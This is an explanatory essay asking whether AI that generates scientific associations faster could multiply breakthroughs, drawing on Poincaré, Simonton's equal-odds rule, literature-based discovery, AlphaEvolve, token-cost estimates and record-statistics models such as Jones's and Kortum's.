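# Could machines multiply scientific breakthroughs by generating ideas faster?

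## What is the argument that faster association means more breakthroughs?

Automated idea generation is the use of computers to propose scientific ideas, such as hypotheses, molecules, programs or steps in a proof. It attracts interest because many discoveries join things people already knew separately, and a computer can try out such combinations much faster than a person can. Large language models, which learn from text on nearly every subject, have made the prospect far more practical. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) collects forecasts from the heads of companies that build these models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects a golden era of discovery within ten years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects biology and medicine to get through 50 to 100 years of research in 5 to 10 years, which would be 5 to 20 times faster. MIT FutureTech accepts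 the direction of these claims but is "cautiously ambivalent" about their size.

An *association* is a proposed link between two or more existing ideas, which a person or machine then checks for anything new and useful. A *candidate* is any idea, molecule, program or proof attempt that nobody has yet shown to work. The *hit rate* is the share of candidates that turn out to be good, and a *verifier* is whatever separates the good ones from the bad, such as a laboratory experiment, a proof checker, a test or a judge.

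### The argument, step by step

1. Discoveries are often new combinations of known ideas. If so, a machine that combines ideas should turn up good ones. Are machine-made ideas varied, and can anyone pick out the good ones?
2. People can examine only a few of the possible combinations. If that is what holds research back, more researchers should mean proportionally more results. Has human research become less productive as effort has grown?
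3. A machine can examine vastly more. How does it generate associations, and how many can it make?
4. Therefore breakthroughs multiply. How much does anyone gain by examining a thousand times more ideas? What happened when earlier computers and robots multiplied the candidates? Do AI research agents discover more when they get more compute? What limits discovery when ideas are plentiful? Has the rate of discovery risen so far?

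The claim about human limits is easy to illustrate. A stock of 100,000 ideas contains about five billion pairs. Someone who spent one minute on each pair, eight hours a day, 250 days a year for 40 years, would get through 4.8 million of them, roughly one in a thousand. Triples are hopeless. (Economists have taken the same explosion of combinations seriously; Martin Weitzman built a model of economic growth on it.)

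The argument also depends on two further assumptions, which people who make it tend to leave unstated. The first is that there are enough extra combinations to make up for any drop in quality compared with the ones people already consider. The second is that verification can keep up. If a laboratory can test 20 candidates a year, a machine that generates 10,000 may help it choose which 20 to test, but the laboratory can still confirm at most 20 a year.

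### What "more breakthroughs" could mean

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because a breakthrough could mean a find that meets a fixed standard or one that beats every earlier find of its kind. By analogy, ten boats on a well-stocked lake will catch about ten times as many fish over the legal size as one boat, but they won't catch a fish ten times as big as the lake record. Each new record also makes the next one harder to set.

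Research has both sorts of target, and *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a 2026 note from the evaluation group METR, tracks examples of each. Ben Green's list of 100 open problems in mathematics is a fixed bar: each problem is either solved or still open. An example of a record is the best proved upper bound on the exponent that describes how fast the work of multiplying two large matrices grows with their size. That bound fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but the six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. Machines could therefore multiply breakthroughs on Green's list without doing the same for the exponent.

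*Research productivity* is the rate of improvement in an outcome divided by the research effort spent on it. If a runner takes a minute off her time every year by training five hours a week, and later needs ten hours a week to take off the same minute, her productivity has halved even though she is improving as fast as before. A machine could likewise speed up discovery by adding a great deal of effort, even while each unit of effort achieves less. The association argument is mostly a claim about adding effort.

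### Poincaré, Mednick and Simonton on how people do it

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré left the best-known first-hand account of discovery by combination. In his essay *L'Invention Mathématique*, known in English as "Mathematical Creation", he recalled his work on what he named Fuchsian functions. For fifteen days he tried to prove that no such functions could exist, trying combinations at his desk without result. Then one evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas collide "until pairs interlocked". By morning he had established that a class of them existed. Later, as he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry, though he had not been thinking about anything related.

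That is a pure case of association, and Poincaré did believe that the most fertile combinations often join elements from distant domains. But he also warned that most such pairings are sterile, and that anybody can make new combinations, so the inventor's job is to choose the useful ones. On his account, the unconscious mind forms a great many combinations, and a feeling for mathematical beauty lets only a few reach awareness. This still left a puzzle, because a mind that formed a small part of all possible combinations at random would probably miss the good one. His tentative solution, in the passage that Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré* reprints, was that earlier conscious work had set only relevant ideas in motion, like atoms unhooked from a wall, so the search had an aim from the start. If he was right, counting pairs understates people's ability to find good ideas, because they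 skip most of the five billion without considering them.

Poincaré thought no machine could do this work, "however perfect", because the rules for choosing are felt rather than formulated, and he could not imagine a sieve that applied them mechanically. He based all this on introspection, mostly his own, and called his views very hypothetical. His objection to machines is also weaker now, because a neural network acquires its preferences from examples, without anyone writing the rules down. The fact that nobody can state the rules therefore no longer shows that such a sieve is impossible. It could still let bad ideas through, as Poincaré's own sometimes did. False ideas came to him with the same feeling of certainty as true ones, and he discovered they were false only when he tried to prove them.

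The American psychologist Sarnoff Mednick used the same idea to explain why some people are more creative than others. In *The associative basis of the creative process*, Mednick (1962) described creative thinking as combining elements in new ways that meet some requirement or prove useful, and held that the more remote the elements, the more creative the result. He thought people differ in how easily they reach remote elements. Scientific American's *The Controlled Chaos of Creativity* gives his example of the word "table". A less creative thinker gets stuck on the strong association "chair", while a more creative one also thinks of "leg" or "food". Mednick's Remote Associates Test measures this ability by asking for the word that links three others, such as fish, mine and rush (the answer is gold).

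If reaching remote ideas is the scarce skill, a machine ought to do very well. But researchers don't know the answer in advance, as the person who sets Mednick's test does. Mednick's definition of creativity also requires a combination to be useful, and a remote one may not be.

Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, has done the most to quantify the idea. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, cites Paul Thagard's analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions, every one of which could be broken down into a combination. The lack of exceptions is slightly suspicious. Simonton counts even special relativity as a combination of representations, and it is hard to imagine what such a wide category would exclude. Even if a historian can take a discovery apart afterwards, it doesn't follow that anyone could have reached it by trying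 combinations beforehand. About a quarter of the discoveries Thagard analysed depended significantly on chance. Alexander Fleming found penicillin because a mould got into one of his bacterial cultures while he was on holiday. Nobody then knew that moulds could kill bacteria, so a machine working through everything in print would have lacked that crucial fact.

Simonton's formal definition makes the difficulty of choosing explicit. He scores the creativity of a combination as

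c = (1 − p) · u · (1 − v)

where p is the probability that the thinker produces it straight away, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the thinker knew about its usefulness in advance. All three run from 0 to 1. A fairly unlikely idea (p = 0.2) that mostly works (u = 0.8) and began as a hunch (v = 0.5) scores 0.32. Because the terms multiply, a zero in any one of them wipes out the score, so very creative combinations are rare and sit in a long, thin upper tail. And because v is low for exactly those combinations, somebody has to test them.

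His most relevant finding concerns quantity. Simonton, in *Select Publication Abstracts*, summarises two early studies. In 1977 he divided the lives of ten classical composers into five-year periods and found that the number of major works followed from the number of works of all kinds. In 1985 he compared four models of the careers of ten distinguished psychologists, including one in which success rises with expertise and one in which it favours the young. The model that fit was a constant probability of success per publication. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write the resulting "equal odds" rule as

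H = ρT + u

where H is a scientist's number of hits, T the total number of works, ρ the hit rate, and u (a different u from the one above) a term for luck and individual differences. With a hit rate of one in twenty, 40 papers bring two hits on average and 400 bring twenty.

Later work on much larger samples mostly supports the rule. Michalska-Smith and Allesina (2017), in *And, not or*, took nearly 200,000 papers by more than 1,600 members of the US National Academy of Sciences and compared each scientist with himself or herself in different years. In productive years the most cited paper did better and the least cited did worse, while the average stayed put. They then shuffled each author's citation counts at random among that author's own papers, and almost the same pattern came back. More papers meant more draws from the same urn. (The real records fell slightly short of the shuffled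 ones in most comparisons, so haste may carry a small cost.)

*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports that each work in a career is equally likely to be its biggest hit, but that the typical impact of a work varies widely from person to person. Elsberg was one of the most prolific of the 50 eminent neurosurgeons whom Forthmann and Dumas examined, but he ranked near the bottom on hit rate once they separated it from output.

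The rule is weak evidence about machines. It counts finished works, each of which had already passed its author's own judgement and often a referee's, so a machine's raw candidates aren't comparable. We also can't infer from it what a machine's hit rate would be, or whether that rate would hold if output rose a thousandfold, far beyond the range of any human career.

### The strongest case for a machine

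Even so, the case for a machine is good. If the richest combinations lie between distant fields, the ideal searcher would know every field, and hardly any scientist has mastered more than two. A language model has been trained on text from all of them, and can try a link between soil chemistry and kidney disease about as easily as a link within either subject. Training a scientist takes decades and produces one scientist, whereas a trained model is a file, and its owner can run thousands of copies in parallel on different problems. A model can also work without rest, while Poincaré worked on his functions for an hour or two a day. *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes Anthropic's account of engineers with no formal security training who asked its Mythos Preview model to find software vulnerabilities overnight and woke to a complete, working exploit.

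Volume can also make up for poor quality. In Simonton's equation, a machine with a hundredth of a scientist's hit rate and a thousand times the output still produces ten times the hits. The writer Gwern accepts a similar trade in the essay *LLM Daydreaming*, which proposes a loop that pairs concepts at random and keeps the few results a critic model rates highly. A low hit rate alone therefore doesn't defeat the argument. The argument would be weaker if the hit rate fell as fast as output rose, or if the verifier were too slow or too expensive to find the hits.

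*Compute*, the amount of computation used, comes in two forms. *Inference compute* is used to run a trained model, for example on longer reasoning or more attempts. *Experimental compute* is used to test ideas, as when researchers train a small model to see whether a new method helps. The association argument is about inference compute. For a baker, inference compute is like time spent thinking up recipes, and experimental compute is like time in the oven. A baker who thinks ten times faster and still has one oven will choose better recipes, perhaps much better ones, but will not bake ten times as many loaves.

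### Patel's question

For a while, a simple reply to this argument was that such machines already existed and had produced no breakthroughs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed this point hardest. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* printed one version in February 2025. Patel argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised so much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see a cure in that, and he asked why the models had made no such connection. The blog had joked in 2023 that they probably had, but that nobody had asked them. By 2025 that seemed less clear, and Patel reported no good answers. In April 2025 he raised the question again with the writer Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, saying that the models had memorised practically every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made a single discovery.

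The question was reasonable at the time. Poincaré described similar people, with uncommon memory and great powers of attention, who learn mathematics detail by detail, understand it, sometimes apply it, and "cannot create". But the question's description of AI is now out of date. In 2026, according to METR's note, AI helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture and to settle Problem 44 on Green's list, among much else.

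What changed is less certain. Gwern had suspected that models fell short because they could not learn from experience and did no background thinking. METR's note offers another possible explanation, a shift from training on text that people wrote towards training against outcomes that a computer can check. That would mean models had lacked something closer to Poincaré's sieve than to a bigger stock of ideas. Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, also fits Poincaré's picture. An Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. The search had a target from the start, so it differs from what Patel had in mind, which was noticing a cure without having been asked to look for one.

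## How does a machine generate associations, and how many can it make?

Patel imagined a machine noticing a cure because two separate causes produce the same symptom. Something close to that happened in 1986, with hardly any computing. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared about 2,000 articles on Raynaud's syndrome, which makes the fingers and toes cold and numb, with about 1,000 articles on dietary fish oil. The Raynaud's articles linked the syndrome to blood viscosity (how thick and slow-flowing the blood is), and the fish-oil articles reported that fish oil lowers it. Both sets of articles also discussed platelet clumping and blood vessel reactions, yet researchers in the two fields seem to have ignored each other's work. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's, and a later clinical study gave the idea some support.

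Information scientists now call his method *literature-based discovery*. If one literature links A with B, and another links B with C, then A with C is worth testing. A computer can follow the recipe like this:

1. Take a problem, A, and list the terms that occur often in articles about it. These are the Bs.
2. For each B, list the terms that occur often with it in other articles. These are the Cs.
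3. Strike out every C that already appears with A in print.
4. Rank what remains, for instance by how many different Bs lead to each C, and give the top of the list to somebody who knows the subject.

Striking out the published links is a rough test of novelty, since somebody may have tried the idea and never written it up. A worse problem is the number of candidates. If every term has 500 companions, two steps reach up to 250,000 Cs, and a B as common as "inflammation" connects almost everything to almost everything. The logic is also only suggestive, since a treatment that thins the blood will help Raynaud's patients only if thick blood helps cause their symptoms. Because the method produces thousands of candidates, its usefulness depends mostly on how well it ranks them.

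### From links to distances

Swanson's scheme treats two terms as either linked or unlinked. A *word embedding* gives degrees instead. A program reads a large body of text and assigns each word a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, adjusting them until words that occur in similar surroundings have similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists a and b is their cosine similarity:

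cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. A material's name can be close to the word "thermoelectric" even if no abstract mentions the two together, because both appear alongside the same words. In effect, the program counts thousands of these shared words, or Bs, at once.

In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained an embedding of this kind on materials-science abstracts and looked for the materials nearest to useful properties, such as thermoelectricity, the ability to turn heat into electric current. In a backtest, they trained the program only on papers from before a chosen year, then counted how many of its top suggestions later papers confirmed.

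Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, repeated that set-up exactly, then added information about the scientists. They used 1.5 million articles on inorganic materials, a pool of 100,000 compounds and a cut-off of 2001. The program selected 50 materials for each of three properties, and they followed the literature to the end of 2018 to see which ones appeared.

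Sourati and Evans built their own model from random walks through the record of who published what. A walk starts at a property, jumps to a random article that mentions it, moves to a material or an author in that article, jumps to another article with the same material or author, and so on. Suppose a chemist who once worked on lead titanate starts studying ferroelectricity. She is more likely than her colleagues to wonder whether lead titanate is ferroelectric, and walks through her name will often connect the material to the property. Sourati and Evans then deleted the authors' names from the walks and trained an embedding on what was left, treating each walk as a sentence.

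This roughly doubled the share of correct predictions for the three properties. In a second backtest, with about 4,000 approved drugs and 100 diseases, the gain over the text-only model was 43%. The third backtest started in 2020 and was for COVID-19 treatments. By July 2021, 42% of the drugs the model selected had reached a clinical trial, compared with 12% for the text-only model. In a list of 50 drugs, that is about 21 compared with 6.

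Those numbers are impressive, but a drug counted as a hit in the COVID-19 test if somebody had started a trial of it, whether or not it worked. Progesterone counted because two trials began, both based on much the same reasoning that the walks had traced. The backtests therefore measure how well a program predicts what scientists will investigate, and Sourati and Evans say that their models succeed by "predicting human predictions". The drug predictions were also best for diseases whose drugs the literature already mentioned often, so the associations were not remote. Walks that avoided authors still beat the text-only model comfortably, so some of the gain didn't depend on information about people. It probably came from leaving out the vague words that fill abstracts.

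A program that only anticipates researchers could usefully bring their discoveries forward by some years, but it wouldn't add discoveries they would have missed. Sourati and Evans tried to find those too. They scored each material by combining its plausibility, taken from the text embedding, with its distance from the people who study the property. A parameter called β sets the mixture. At −1 the program picks the materials most familiar to the experts, at 0 it considers only plausibility, and at 1 it picks the materials least familiar to them, regardless of plausibility. Most of the unfamiliar suggestions had no experimental record, so Sourati and Evans evaluated them with physics calculations and maps of protein interactions, which they could do for about 45% of the properties.

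As β rose above zero, the chance that scientists would publish on a suggestion fell steeply, but its theoretical grade held up until β reached about 0.4. The best range was usually 0.2 to 0.3, where suggestions for many properties graded better than published discoveries. This result supports the association argument more than any other in this line of work, because it suggests that there are good combinations that nobody is looking for. But the grades come from models, and nobody had yet made the materials or given the drugs to patients.

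More searching doesn't always help even at this stage. Wu, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs*, reran the thermoelectric and COVID-19 tests with different numbers of walks. Too few walks covered the graph incompletely, but beyond some point extra walks could make the forecast worse, and the best number differed from task to task. A forecaster would normally learn that number only after the discoveries had happened. To estimate it beforehand, Wu and colleagues rank the candidates twice, once by closeness to the property and once by closeness to materials already known to have it, and stop adding walks when the agreement between the two lists levels off. When they counted hits over a broad list of candidates, this method came within 1.86 percentage points, on average, of the best choice in hindsight.

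### Gwern's day-dreaming loop

An embedding can rank a pair, but it can't say what the connection between the two ideas would be. A language model can at least try. The day-dreaming loop in *LLM Daydreaming* is the plainest design for making one do so, and it has four steps:

1. Draw two concepts at random from a store.
2. Ask a generator model for a non-obvious link. Are the two analogous? Could one solve a problem in the other's field? Do they contradict each other somewhere?
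3. Ask a critic model to score the answer from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Put the good answers back in the store, where later draws can combine them with everything else.

The design is interesting because it puts the answers back into the store. In a store of a million concepts, each new entry creates a million new pairs to search. This is also why Gwern ignores triples. If two of the three ideas make a good pair, the loop stores that pair as a single entry and can join the third idea to it later. The loop would miss a triple in which no two ideas are interesting together, but Gwern suspects such cases are too rare to matter.

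Gwern estimates that undirected daydreaming could cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, by analogy with how much background thinking the human brain seems to do. The estimate is very loose, and the same passage also suggests about 100 times. The essay starts from the premise that no language model had yet made a genuine breakthrough. Like Patel's question, that premise is now out of date, though not because of undirected daydreaming.

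A few people have built something like it. In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, the programmer Sean Goedecke describes trying the loop with five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Given two random ideas, the models produced only vague ones. Asked to connect fungal networks with touch screens, a model might propose touch screens that use the networked nature of fungi, without explaining what that would look like. Random facts were also hard to get, because a model asked for one kept returning the same small set. Goedecke instead asked for twenty facts about one discipline after another and pasted them into a file. He also tried filling the prompt with poetry to loosen the model up, but it had no effect.

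The results improved when he restricted the ideas to mechanisms and gave the system a specific problem, one he knew well enough to tell a good answer from a bad one. It then produced a few ideas that were new to him and seemed promising. He was the only judge of them, so this is a long way from a discovery. Still, the loop worked better as it became less like free daydreaming and more like Poincaré's prepared mind.

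*ReMIND* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, which gives the same prompts to a "wake" module and a "dream" module. The modules differ only in temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. One of its pairs is the periodic table and tarot divination. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) removes the prompts and lets a base model, one not yet trained to act as an assistant, keep reading and extending its own text. Within a few hundred tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of a word), the output degenerates and does not recover. When the subject was changed every so often, other language models rated the text higher for surprise and connection, though a later section considers whether such judges can be trusted. A loop evidently needs a steady supply of new material from outside.

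### Evolving programs

The most productive method so far starts from a problem whose answers a computer can score, rather than from random pairs. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a scoring function and a starting program, which can be crude. The system picks a promising program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and prompts a language model to suggest changes to the code. It makes the changes, runs and scores the new program, stores it in the database, and repeats the process. It runs easy tests first to avoid wasting time on hard tests of broken programs. A small, fast model supplies most of the suggestions, and a larger one contributes occasional better ones.

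The model forms associations by combining pieces of earlier programs with the mathematics and programming it learned in training. The system then keeps or discards each suggestion based on its score.

AlphaEvolve can also examine many candidates with few model calls, using what *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) calls search mode. If the task is to pack shapes as tightly as possible, the model writes a program that searches for packings rather than one that outputs a single packing, and the system runs that program for, say, 100 seconds. Calling the model is slow and expensive compared with checking a packing, so it helps that one call can lead to a search through millions of packings, and a thousand calls can cover billions. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model samples for a task, whereas FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system,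 needed millions.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also improved 14 methods for multiplying matrices of particular sizes. The most famous of these multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, the first improvement in that setting for 56 years.

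Saving one multiplication also reduces the work for larger matrices, which can be cut into a 4×4 grid of blocks and multiplied by applying the method repeatedly. The work then grows as the size of the matrix to the power log₄ 49 ≈ 2.807 with Strassen's method and log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792 with the new one. Other methods had achieved lower exponents than either of these decades earlier. AlphaEvolve therefore broke a long-standing record for 4×4 matrices, but not the more celebrated record for the lowest exponent. Many of its other gains were even smaller. For example, it lowered the best bound on a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

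Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, then tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some of them already solved. In most cases the system rediscovered the best known answer, and in several it improved on that answer. Preparing each problem took, on average, a few hours at most. They conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding things already within reach of current mathematics that people had missed because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to find. This is close to the association argument. They think the system is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

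They also found that it did much better for users who knew the subject. In one experiment, they asked for the smallest possible sets of points with a particular property. Without hints, the system fell short of the best known result. When they told it that a set of the better size existed, without saying how to build one, it improved immediately and eventually found several of that size. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts spending many months specifying what they wanted before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. That is hard to reconcile with a few hours of preparation, unless the difference is that problems from the mathematical literature usually come with a number to maximise, unlike most scientific problems.

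Outside mathematics, the gains have mostly been in engineering. According to Google Cloud, a scheduling method that AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, also reports a 30% cut in one kind of DNA-sequencing error and a model for electricity grids that now finds a workable solution over 88% of the time, up from 14%. In both sources, Google is describing its own product. But the method doesn't depend on Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

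All of this depends on automatic scoring. Novikov and colleagues excluded tasks that need manual experiments, which would have excluded the fish oil hypothesis.

### How many pairs, and at what price?

Suppose somebody did want to try everything. Ten million papers form

10⁷ × (10⁷ − 1) / 2 ≈ 5 × 10¹³ pairs.

A machine that examined 1,000 pairs of papers a second would need about 1,600 years to get through every pair. At a million pairs a second, it would need about 1.6 years. A thousand tokens per pair would be enough for two abstracts and a paragraph of comment. At $1 per million tokens, examining every pair this way would cost $50 billion. Reading both papers in full would cost at least ten times as much.

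For a more recent price, the research group Epoch AI has tracked what it costs to reach a given score on a test. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 answered PhD-level science questions, 75% of them correctly, for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. If judging a pair of papers takes about as much thought as one of those questions, the bill for all the pairs looks like this:

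| Basis | Cost per pair | Cost of 5 × 10¹³ pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens at $1 per million | $0.001 | $50 billion |
| o3, January 2025 | $0.30 | $15 trillion |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, mid-2026 | $0.0004 | $20 billion |

At the start of 2025, the survey would have cost about half the yearly output of the United States, but by mid-2026 a single large company could pay for it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the survey's $20 billion cost is about six months of that spending. Keeping the survey up to date would cost another $4,000 for each new paper, which adds ten million pairs.

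Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. If that continued, the $20 billion would shrink to about $1.5 billion by mid-2027 and $120 million by mid-2028. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites declines of about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. All these estimates are for a fixed level of performance, so they don't mean that the best model of the day gets cheaper to use. If judging remote associations well requires the best model, the bill will be much higher than $20 billion.

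There are about 3.3 million times as many triples of papers as pairs. Even if prices kept falling 13-fold a year, it would take almost six more years for all the triples to cost what all the pairs cost now.

Capacity matters as well as price, because tokens can be bought only if chips are free to produce them. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, and the comparable figure for raw computing capacity is 2.6 times. Multiplying the 4.6 by the 13 would double-count better chips, which contribute to both. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. If each examined one pair a minute and did no other work, they would finish all 5 × 10¹³ pairs in about 17 days. But other uses compete for the same capacity,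 and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

A researcher can compare papers by their embeddings first, instead of paying a language model to read every pair. With an embedding of 200 numbers per paper, comparing two papers takes about 400 arithmetic operations, and comparing every pair takes about 2 × 10¹⁶, which one modern AI chip can do in minutes. The researcher could then send only the closest one in a million pairs, or 50 million pairs, to a language model. At 1,000 pairs a second and $0.0004 per pair, this would take 14 hours and cost $20,000, which a university department could afford today.

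Choosing the closest pairs in an embedding favours papers that already appear in similar contexts, and a specialist is most likely to think of those pairs unaided. Gwern worries that the most distant connections may be the important ones, in which case no filter that needs little compute will find them. Setting Sourati and Evans's parameter to 0.2 or 0.3 is one attempt at a compromise, since it keeps some evidence of plausibility while moving away from where most researchers already work. But this still relies on the text for evidence of plausibility, so a pair that looks absurd on that evidence would never reach the model.

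## How much is gained by examining a thousand times more ideas?

The simplest model of searching for ideas is drawing tickets from a lottery drum. Each ticket is an idea with a number on it for how good the idea is, and nobody can read the number without testing the idea. The draws are independent, so a good ticket gives no clue about where to find another. Researchers do have some clues, but independent draws give exact answers, which make it easier to see how much a better way of choosing would help. We also assume for now that testing keeps pace, so a thousand times more ideas means a thousand times more tested ideas.

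### Hits and records

If each idea has a chance p of meeting a fixed standard, K ideas will include Kp successes on average, as in the equal-odds rule. Examining a thousand times more ideas would therefore yield a thousand times more successes on average.

That holds when the supply of targets is practically unlimited, as with molecules that bind to a protein. A list of problems is different, because nobody needs to solve the same problem twice. If each attempt at a problem has a chance p of success, the chance of solving it at least once in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which can't exceed 1. Imagine 100 problems. For ten, one attempt in a thousand succeeds, for another ten, one in 10,000, and so on up to the last ten, for which one in a trillion succeeds. A machine that makes a million attempts at each problem will solve about 37 of them, and one that makes a billion will solve about 67.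 If Green's list is anything like this, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about ten solutions until the list runs out.

Records are harder still to multiply. Among K independent draws, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest draw is the best so far is 1/K. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, gives the example of daily temperatures in Palo Alto. If the days were independent and alike, the chance of a record high on day K would be 1/K. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records:

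1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K ≈ ln K + 0.58

That is 14.4 records for a million draws and 21.3 for a billion. The other 999 million draws bring only about seven more.

Testing ideas faster has more effect on how soon records arrive than on how many there are in total. Suppose a field has tested 20,000 ideas a year for 50 years, a million in all. At the same pace it can expect 0.18 records in the next ten years. With a machine that tests 20 million ideas a year it can expect 5.3, three of them in the first year. By the tenth year, however, records would arrive only about six times as often as without the machine, and after a century only 1.5 times as often, so extrapolating from the first year would greatly overestimate the later gains.

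### How much better is the best idea?

The number of records doesn't depend on how quality varies from idea to idea, but their size does. Jones proves a theorem that connects the two. Write F̄(x) for the chance that a single draw is at least as good as x, and Z_K for the best of K draws. Then, as K grows,

Pr[K · F̄(Z_K) ≥ m] → e^(−m)

After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the current best is about 1/K, multiplied by a random factor that averages 1. The factor accounts for luck, since a field that happened to find an exceptionally good idea early is less likely to beat it on the next draw.

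The result follows because the best of K draws falls below x only if all K do, which has probability (1 − F̄(x))^K. When F̄(x) = m/K, this probability is (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^(−m) as K grows. This holds for any continuous distribution whose tail keeps falling, even when quality has a ceiling.

The typical best of K ideas is the value of x at which F̄(x) = 1/K. In a *Pareto* distribution, which roughly describes large fortunes and city sizes, F̄(x) = x^(−α), where a larger exponent α means a thinner upper tail. The best of K ideas is about K^(1/α). With an exponent of 3, going from a million ideas to a billion raises the best from 100 to 1,000, making it 10 times better. With an exponent of 2, it is about 32 times better. In an exponential distribution, F̄(x) = e^(−x), and the best is about ln K, which rises from 13.8 to 20.7, making it 1.5 times better.

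| Distribution of quality | Best of a million | Best of a billion | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32 times |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| Lognormal | 116 | 403 | 3.5 times |
| Exponential | 13.8 | 20.7 | 1.5 times |
| Normal (bell curve) | 4.75 | 6.00 | 1.3 times |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 | almost none |

The units differ from row to row, so only the last column allows comparisons. Every row contains the same seven extra records. In the exponential row, each record adds about 1 to the previous one, however high that was, while in the row for a Pareto exponent of 3, each typically multiplies the previous one by about 1.4. AlphaEvolve's tiny improvement on the Erdős overlap bound seems to belong at the bottom of the table. A bound of that kind can't go below the true value, and people had probably come close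 to it already.

Nobody knows which row describes scientific ideas in general, and the answer can change with the unit used to measure their value. Earthquake magnitudes follow a roughly exponential distribution, but the energy released follows a Pareto distribution, because each step in magnitude multiplies the energy. Similarly, the effects of different drugs could look thin-tailed on a doctor's rating scale but fat-tailed when measured in lives saved.

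The quality of the machine's ideas matters too. If good ideas of every grade are a hundred times rarer in its output than in a scientist's, a thousandfold increase in ideas still produces ten times as many hits, as in Simonton's equation. With a Pareto exponent of 3, the machine's best idea is then about 2.2 times as good as the scientist's best.

A thinner tail lowers the machine's best score much more. If scientists' ideas have an exponent of 2 and the machine's have an exponent of 4, the scientists' best idea in a million scores 1,000, while the machine's best in a billion scores only 178. The machine would need to generate a trillion ideas to match the scientists' best. A machine whose ideas are only slightly worse on average could therefore have far worse top ideas, and you couldn't detect this from its average output.

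### Kortum's puzzle

Whether seven records is a poor return on 999 million tests depends on how often records normally arrive. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, set out to explain why American research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant (the next section covers the evidence that research productivity has declined). In his model, researchers draw new production techniques from a probability distribution, and breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances.

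Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the work, sets out the mechanism most simply. An idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier patent on the same product, so a patent is a record. The distribution of undiscovered techniques never changes. With K ideas already tried, the yearly flow of patents on a product is the number of new draws divided by K. To keep that flow constant, the number of draws has to grow by a constant percentage a year. And for productivity also to grow by a constant percentage, each record must be a constant percentage improvement on average, which requires a Pareto tail. The growth rate of productivity is then

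g = (growth rate of draws) / α

A sixfold rise in 40 years is about 4.5% a year. If draws grow at that pace, each product gets a better technique about once in 22 years, and the seven extra records from a thousandfold rise in draws equal about 154 years of progress. This figure doesn't depend on the exponent, because a fatter tail speeds up ordinary progress as much as it speeds up the machine's. Even if the machine's ideas are a hundred times less likely to be good, a thousandfold increase still yields about 51 years of progress at the old pace.

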